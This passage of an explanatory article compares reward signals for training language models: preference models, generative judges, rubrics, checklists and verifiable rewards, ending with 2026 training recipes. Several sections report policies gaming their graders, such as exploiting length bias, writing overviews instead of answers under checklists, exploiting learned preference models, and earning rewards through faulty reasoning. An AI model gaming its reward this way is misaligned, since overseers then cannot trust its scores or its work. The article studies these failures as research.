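One possible explanation is that random grading mistakes can average out during training, while the model learns to exploit predictable ones. Suppose a grader gives good summaries 1 and bad ones 0, but reverses its verdict at random with probability $q$. A good summary then earns $1-q$ on average and a bad one earns $q$, so the difference shrinks from 1 to $1-2q$. Good summaries still earn more on average for any $q$ below one half.

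If the grader reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, training the policy from the start of this section with $\beta=0.1$ produces good summaries 99% of the time. With the preference model that overrated long summaries, the figure was 4%, although that model misranked only 7% of the original pairs.

Experiments with artificial noise support this account. Plesner and two of his co-authors had earlier randomly reversed up to 20% of programming test results, and the trained policies scored only about one point lower. Aouad and colleagues instead added noise to the comparisons, which changed 33.6% of the labels, and the gain still followed much the same curve. In both cases the errors were unrelated to the style of the answer, so the policies had no pattern to exploit.

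The results of the medical, legal and financial experiments are harder to explain. The graders were real language models, whose mistakes are surely not all random, yet training with most of them still worked. One reason may be that a list of criteria limits the reward, so an answer that fools the grader can score no higher than a good one. In the summary example, if the long bad summaries had scored 1 instead of 1.5, even the hardest training would have left 86% good summaries. The training may also have been too short for the policies to find the graders' weaknesses. Language models also graded the finished policies, so exploiting any bias they shared with the training graders would have looked like improvement. Plesner and colleagues did not test for exploitable biases, and they cite another 2026 experiment in which policies did learn to exploit their judges.

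Results from two of their graders suggest that the kind of error matters more than how many errors there are. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the leading models equally well, each scoring 0.76 where 1 is perfect agreement. Training against Gemma produced one of the best policies, but training against Qwen produced one that scored worse than before training. That policy had started as a copy of Qwen, and a model that grades its own copy may well share its blind spots, though the researchers did not establish the cause. Settling the question would require training the same policy on two scores with equal error rates, one with random errors and the other with errors in a consistent direction, and having people judge the results.

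## Should the judge be a learned score, a written judgement or a program?

A preference model that returns one learned number is no longer the only common judge. Developers also use language models that write an assessment before scoring, rubrics that a model applies one criterion at a time, and programs that run an exact check. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the post about the unpaid rent, in no more than two sentences. Each judge handles the request differently:

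| Judge | What it receives | What it computes | Cost per summary | How a bad summary can fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | The post and the summary | One number, such as 1.7 for A and −0.4 for B | One pass through the model, with no text to generate | By sharing surface features with good answers, such as length |
| Generative judge | The post and one or more summaries | A written assessment that ends in a score from 1 to 10 | Often hundreds of generated tokens, times the number of votes | By sounding convincing, or by failing in a way the assessment overlooks |
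| Rubric | The post, the summary and a list of criteria | A yes or no for each criterion, then a weighted average | Up to one model call per criterion, plus writing the list once per prompt | By meeting every criterion and failing at something the list leaves out |
| Program | The summary, and sometimes a correct answer | Whether the text passes an exact test | Almost nothing | By passing the test without doing the task |

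A program can enforce the two-sentence limit almost perfectly, but A and B both meet it. A program that looked for the words "rent" and "deposit" would reject B, but it would also accept those two words on their own and reject a good summary that said the flatmate "hasn't paid since March".

### Judges that write before they score

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a generative judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, from Google's Gemma 2 27B. Given a prompt and any number of answers, the judge writes principles that suit the request, such as "the summary should say what the poster needs help with". It then assesses the answers against these principles and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

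In the first of two training stages, an existing model writes several judgements for each item in a preference dataset. The researchers discard every judgement that fails to give the best answer the highest score. They also discard items on which every judgement was right, because these are too easy to teach the judge anything. They then train the judge to imitate the remaining judgements. For some hard items the model almost never judges correctly, so the researchers tell it which answer is best before it writes its judgement. When told the answer, the model sometimes takes shortcuts in its judgements, especially on reasoning tasks.

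The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The judge writes its principles and assessment, then receives a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 if it didn't. Ordinary comparisons therefore still supply the training signal, but they are no longer used to fit a single score directly. Removing the principles lowered the judge's average over four benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5.

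Liu and colleagues then have the judge assess the same answers several times, in shuffled order, and add up the scores. If $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ in judgement $j$, the total after $k$ judgements is

$$S_i^*=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}$$

With eight judgements the total can take any value from 8 to 80, so two good summaries that would both score 8 in a single judgement can get different totals. Each judgement also uses its own principles, so the total reflects more points of view. Repeating the judgement doesn't help with an ordinary preference model, because it returns the same number every time.

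The researchers also trained a filter to predict whether a judgement is correct. It gives each judgement a single learned score, and they added up only the half of the judgements with the highest scores.

| Judgements per item | Average without filter | Average with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The researchers also trained a 671-billion-parameter judge in a similar way. On RewardBench, adding up 32 judgements per item let the 27-billion-parameter judge match the larger one, which judged each item once.

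Still, the gains are much smaller than they would be if the errors were independent. If every item were equally hard and each judgement had an independent 68% chance of being right, a majority vote of 32 judgements would be right about 98% of the time. The judge must therefore repeat most of its mistakes, which more votes can't remove.

Written judgements also did not help on every benchmark. The paper compares the generative judge with an ordinary Bradley–Terry preference model trained from the same base model on the compatible part of the same data. The judge did better on RewardBench (86.0 against 81.7) and much better on RMB, another broad benchmark (69.0 against 57.9). The ordinary model did better on both parts of PPE, scoring 68.3 against 64.7 on human votes and 66.7 against 59.8 on answers that a program had checked. Surprisingly, the judge was worse at recognising correct answers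 even though it can reason in writing, and the paper lists such tasks among those that remain difficult for the judge.

The other drawback of written judgements is the computation they need. Training InstructGPT with reinforcement learning involved scoring 256,000 answers, and writing eight judgements of each would have meant about two million assessments.

### Joining a fast score to a slow judgement

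Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, try to have the judge write out its reasoning only when needed. Their judge, trained from Qwen3 8B, sees two answers labelled A and B. Its first token is a verdict, which takes a single pass, like an ordinary score. If that verdict is uncertain, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a final verdict.

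The slow mode starts only if two measurements both show that the model has low confidence. The first is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The second reflects how much probability the model gives to tokens other than A and B.

Across three benchmarks, the fast mode alone averaged 77.6 and the slow mode 84.2. Combining them scored 84.3 and used 22.5% fewer tokens than the slow mode. The saving was smallest on JudgeBench, a harder test, at 6.2%, compared with 39.1% on RewardBench.

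A purely learned score, from the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with the same base model, came close to this result with an average of 83.2. But that model trained on about 20 million examples, compared with 20,000 for Wu and colleagues' judge. Writing out a judgement may partly make up for a lack of preference data, which would matter most to developers who can't afford much of it.

### From a rubric to a reward

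A generative judge invents its criteria each time. A rubric fixes them in advance, so every answer to a prompt faces the same ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward with a weighted average. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be the criterion's weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

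Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric for the rent post could look like this, if summary C mentions the lease as well as the rent:

| Criterion | Weight | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that two months' rent is unpaid | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the poster wants to keep the deposit | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
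| Says that the lease is in the poster's name alone | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids invented facts | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads smoothly | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

The reward shows where each summary lost points, which a single learned score can't do. It also gives B almost a third of the maximum, even though B misses the point. In a second version, a language model reads the whole rubric and returns one score from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. This version did better overall, though its scores are harder to trace.

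The researchers gave GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models, about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts with reference answers, and had them write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using the small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. The resulting policies scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than policies trained on the same judge's scores without a rubric. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. Using one generic rubric for all prompts worked worse than using a separate rubric for each.

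A further experiment used 3,500 prompts from HealthBench for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

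The best rubric beat the plain judge by 12.0 points, but just showing the judge a reference answer gained 7.8 points, so most of the rubric's advantage could have come from the information in the reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat comparison with a reference, but the gap in this experiment is 0.3 points.

Imitating the experts came last, but HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which favours policies trained on rubrics. GPT-4o mini graded answers during training and also graded the finished policies for the main results, so those results would not have revealed any flaws it consistently missed.

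### Checklists against preference models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two kinds of judge on the same policy. The researchers made checklists for 130,000 real requests to chatbots. For each request, several small models wrote answers of varying quality, and Qwen2.5 72B listed the ways an answer could fail. This produced better checklists than asking for criteria directly.

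The 72-billion-parameter model then scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as a minimum number of commas, they averaged the program's score with the model's. They combined the item scores, weighted by importance, kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also labelled pairs with two preference models and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

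| Source of the labels | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, strict | Arena Hard | Alpaca Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork preference model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM preference model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

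The checklist did better on the first three tests, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. The Skywork preference model did better on the two tests of general chat, by a wide margin on Alpaca Eval, so the paper's title is too broad. The checklist itself did matter, since the same judge without one made the policy worse on every test.

The checklist scores were also less accurate than the preference models on most of RewardBench. On its safety questions, they were higher for the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork's scores. This is another case where training with a less accurate judge produced a better policy, at least for following instructions.

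One example shows why the researchers combined programs with a model. A user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. One answer is correct, and the other is a garbled mixture of languages. The program that checked for Spanish gave both answers 100, and so did the judge without a checklist. The judge with a checklist gave the correct answer 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

The checklists had loopholes too. In early runs, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers closed this loophole by adding the same item to every checklist, which asks whether the answer addresses the request directly and without irrelevant material. Grading with 25 scores per item took about 92 hours on eight H100 processors. Using 5 scores per item cut this to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, but results were worse on the harder constraints.

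### A rubric still needs a judge

The main objection to rubrics is that they still depend on judgements that can be wrong. Usually one model writes the criteria and another decides whether an answer meets them, and either can make mistakes. In one study covered by Chen, Han and colleagues' survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics had concentrated on features such as format and length, and often missed requirements that a person would take for granted. In another study, naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%.

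This seems to conflict with the HealthBench experiment, where model-written rubrics did as well as human ones, probably because the models had reference answers to work from. Without those answers, the score fell by almost four points.

Some kinds of quality may not divide into criteria. Chen and colleagues cite a study of legal work in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the right order of quality, while direct comparison of pairs reached 0.91. Yes-or-no criteria also stop distinguishing between answers once the answers are good. A clumsy summary with the same facts as A could lose at most the 0.3 points for smoothness, and an outstanding one could not score higher than A.

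Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured how much a rubric's quality affects a judge's accuracy. On 300 of the hard pairs from RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, a judge trained from Qwen3 8B was 61.0% accurate without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. The model wrote all the rubrics itself, and GPT-5 sorted the good from the bad.

Their method learns to write rubrics from ordinary comparisons, with no human-written rubrics. For each comparison, the base model writes 16 rubrics. The researchers measure how each one changes the judge's margin, which is the log-probability of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one:

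$$m(\text{rubric})=\log p(\text{right}\mid\text{rubric})-\log p(\text{wrong}\mid\text{rubric})$$

Suppose the judge slightly prefers B to A, with a margin of −0.2. A rubric based on whether the summary states the poster's problem might raise the margin to 1.5, while one based on whether it sounds friendly might lower the margin to −1.0. The researchers call the first rubric helpful and the second misleading. They use DPO to train a rubric writer to prefer helpful rubrics. They also train the judge to classify rubrics as helpful or not, and to ignore those that aren't.

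With Qwen3 8B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 74.7 to 78.5, the same as with rubrics from a model four times as large. With Tulu 3 8B, the average rose only from 55.0 to 58.3, while rubrics from the larger model raised it to 70.4. Apparently, a model that judges poorly is limited in how much it can learn from its own attempts about what to look for.

### When a program can check the answer

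Mathematics and programming often avoid these problems, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run a set of tests. Researchers call the result a verifiable reward. DeepSeek used such rewards for its reasoning model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes them for a first version, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning without any imitation stage. The total reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

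$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy part checks the answer, which the model must put in a specified place, such as a box. The format part checks that the model puts its reasoning between the required tags.

The researchers avoided learned preference models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. A rule that compares two numbers stays as accurate however much the policy changes, so developers can train against it for much longer.

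A rule has its own blind spot. If a model reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, it earns the full reward. A pass-or-fail reward can also have no variance, since a GRPO group in which all the answers succeed or all fail teaches the policy nothing. If each of $G$ answers succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of eight answers. At a 10% success rate, 43% of groups give no training signal. At a 1% success rate, 92% give none, so the hardest prompts give the least signal.

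In one study, researchers worked on rewriting search queries for a financial company's assistant. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric of four criteria. The reward combined the rubric score with a computed measure of how well the search worked. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. The practical gain was modest. On a public set of questions, the largest improvement in how often the top three results contained the answer was 6%.

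Nobody can write a complete rule for judging answers to most requests, such as those for advice about a flatmate. According to a later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained the full R1 model first by imitation on examples of long reasoning, then by reinforcement learning with rules alone, and then by more imitation. A last round of reinforcement learning kept the rules for reasoning tasks and added preference models for helpfulness and safety. The survey explains that adding preference models was safe only once R1's reasoning was well established.

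### Adding the judges together

Many requests contain some parts that a program can check and others that it can't, as the two-sentence summary does. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine three scores between 0 and 1. A rubric gives $s_r$, a language model's overall impression gives $s_g$, and the share of exact checks that the answer passes gives $s_c$:

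$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the overall impression. If a prompt has no requirement that a program can check, $s_c$ drops out and the divisor becomes $1+\alpha$.

With $\alpha=1$, suppose B has an overall score of 0.3 and a rubric score of 0.31. It keeps to two sentences, so its reward is 0.54. An excellent summary with one sentence too many might have an overall score of 0.9 and a rubric score of 1, but it fails the length check and earns 0.63. The better summary still ranks higher, but only narrowly. When the scores are added, meeting a minor requirement can make up for missing the main one, so the weights need to be chosen carefully.

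The combined reward raised Qwen3.5 35B's score on RewardBench 2 from 80.0 as a plain judge to 85.1, slightly above the 84.1 of Skywork-Reward-V2. Four policies trained with it improved their averages over five tests of instruction following, chat and writing by between 4.7 and 8.7 points. No step used human comparisons, but GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, so the method still relied on a much stronger model to define a good answer.

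### Reasoning trained against a preference model

DeepSeek-R1 might suggest that long reasoning and verifiable rewards belong together. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, separated them. Their policy writes a reasoning trace $z$ and then an answer $y$, and an ordinary preference model scores only the answer:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

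Training makes reasoning that leads to better answers more likely, because those answers get more reward, even though nothing scores the reasoning directly. For the rent post, the policy might learn to list what the poster needs before writing.

The researchers used 7,500 real chat requests and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork preference model. For every policy that reasoned before answering, they trained another the same way to answer without reasoning first. The table shows averages over three chat benchmarks after GRPO.

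| Starting model | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, after imitation | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after imitation | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after imitation | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, after imitation | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no imitation | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no imitation | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Reasoning helped in every case, and it also helped with PPO and DPO. Models of similar size that had learned to reason mostly from mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing, so their reasoning skill had not carried over by itself. Preference models can therefore teach a model to plan answers that no program can check, which rules can't do.

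Performance fell on some tests. The first Llama policy in the table fell from 84.2 to 80.9 on creative writing, and the first Qwen policy lost more than five points on a test of general knowledge. Language models graded the chat benchmarks, so part of the improvement may come from biases they share with the preference model.

### The recipes of 2026

In June 2026 Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who had worked together on open models at the research institute Ai2, reviewed published training recipes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Lambert says preference models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Since DeepSeek-R1, verifiable rewards have mostly taken that role.

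| Model | Developer | Training after the first imitation stage |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo Flash V2 | Xiaomi | About six specialist models, combined into one |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general use |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | More than ten specialists, combined into one |
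| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | More than ten specialists, combined in two rounds |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | Three specialists, imitation of their answers, then more reinforcement learning |

Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Nvidia combine their specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. This works like on-policy context distillation, except that the teacher is the specialist for the subject instead of a prompted model. The final model, or student, gets a signal for every token of its own answers, whereas a preference model or a program usually gives one signal for the whole answer. This stage needs no judge, because judges were already used to train the specialists. Developers adopted the method partly because, when they trained one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks together, gains in one area eventually came with losses in another. The method also lets separate teams work in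 parallel. Nvidia found that it worked poorly when a teacher and the student had gone through very different training.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the largest version, at its highest reasoning effort, beat every earlier open model on reasoning benchmarks but trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro, then the leading closed model, on general knowledge. These results show that the recipe can produce a strong model, but not how much each kind of reward contributed. Weng and colleagues cite the DeepSeek and Xiaomi reports as signs that rubrics, generative judges and programs all have a place in training at this scale.

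Preference training may also have become less common for reasons other than performance. Timbers points out that Nvidia trained its earlier Nemotron 3 Super with several rounds of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and software tasks, then finished with a traditional RLHF stage that brought large gains. He suspects that some developers dropped this stage because of fashion rather than careful testing. DPO has also largely disappeared from the leading recipes, though Lambert thinks teams building a recipe from scratch can still use it to make gains with few resources.

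All of this describes companies that publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed comparable recipes for their current models, so outsiders don't know how they divide training among preference models, rubrics and programs, or how many human comparisons they still use. Lambert guesses that some human preference data remain in the process and that synthetic data play a much larger part. He says the hardest decision to learn about from the laboratories is how they split computation between pre-training and post-training. The published reports also need to be compared with caution. Those for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 give less detail about specialist models than the others do, but Lambert notes that the recipes may be more alike than the descriptions.
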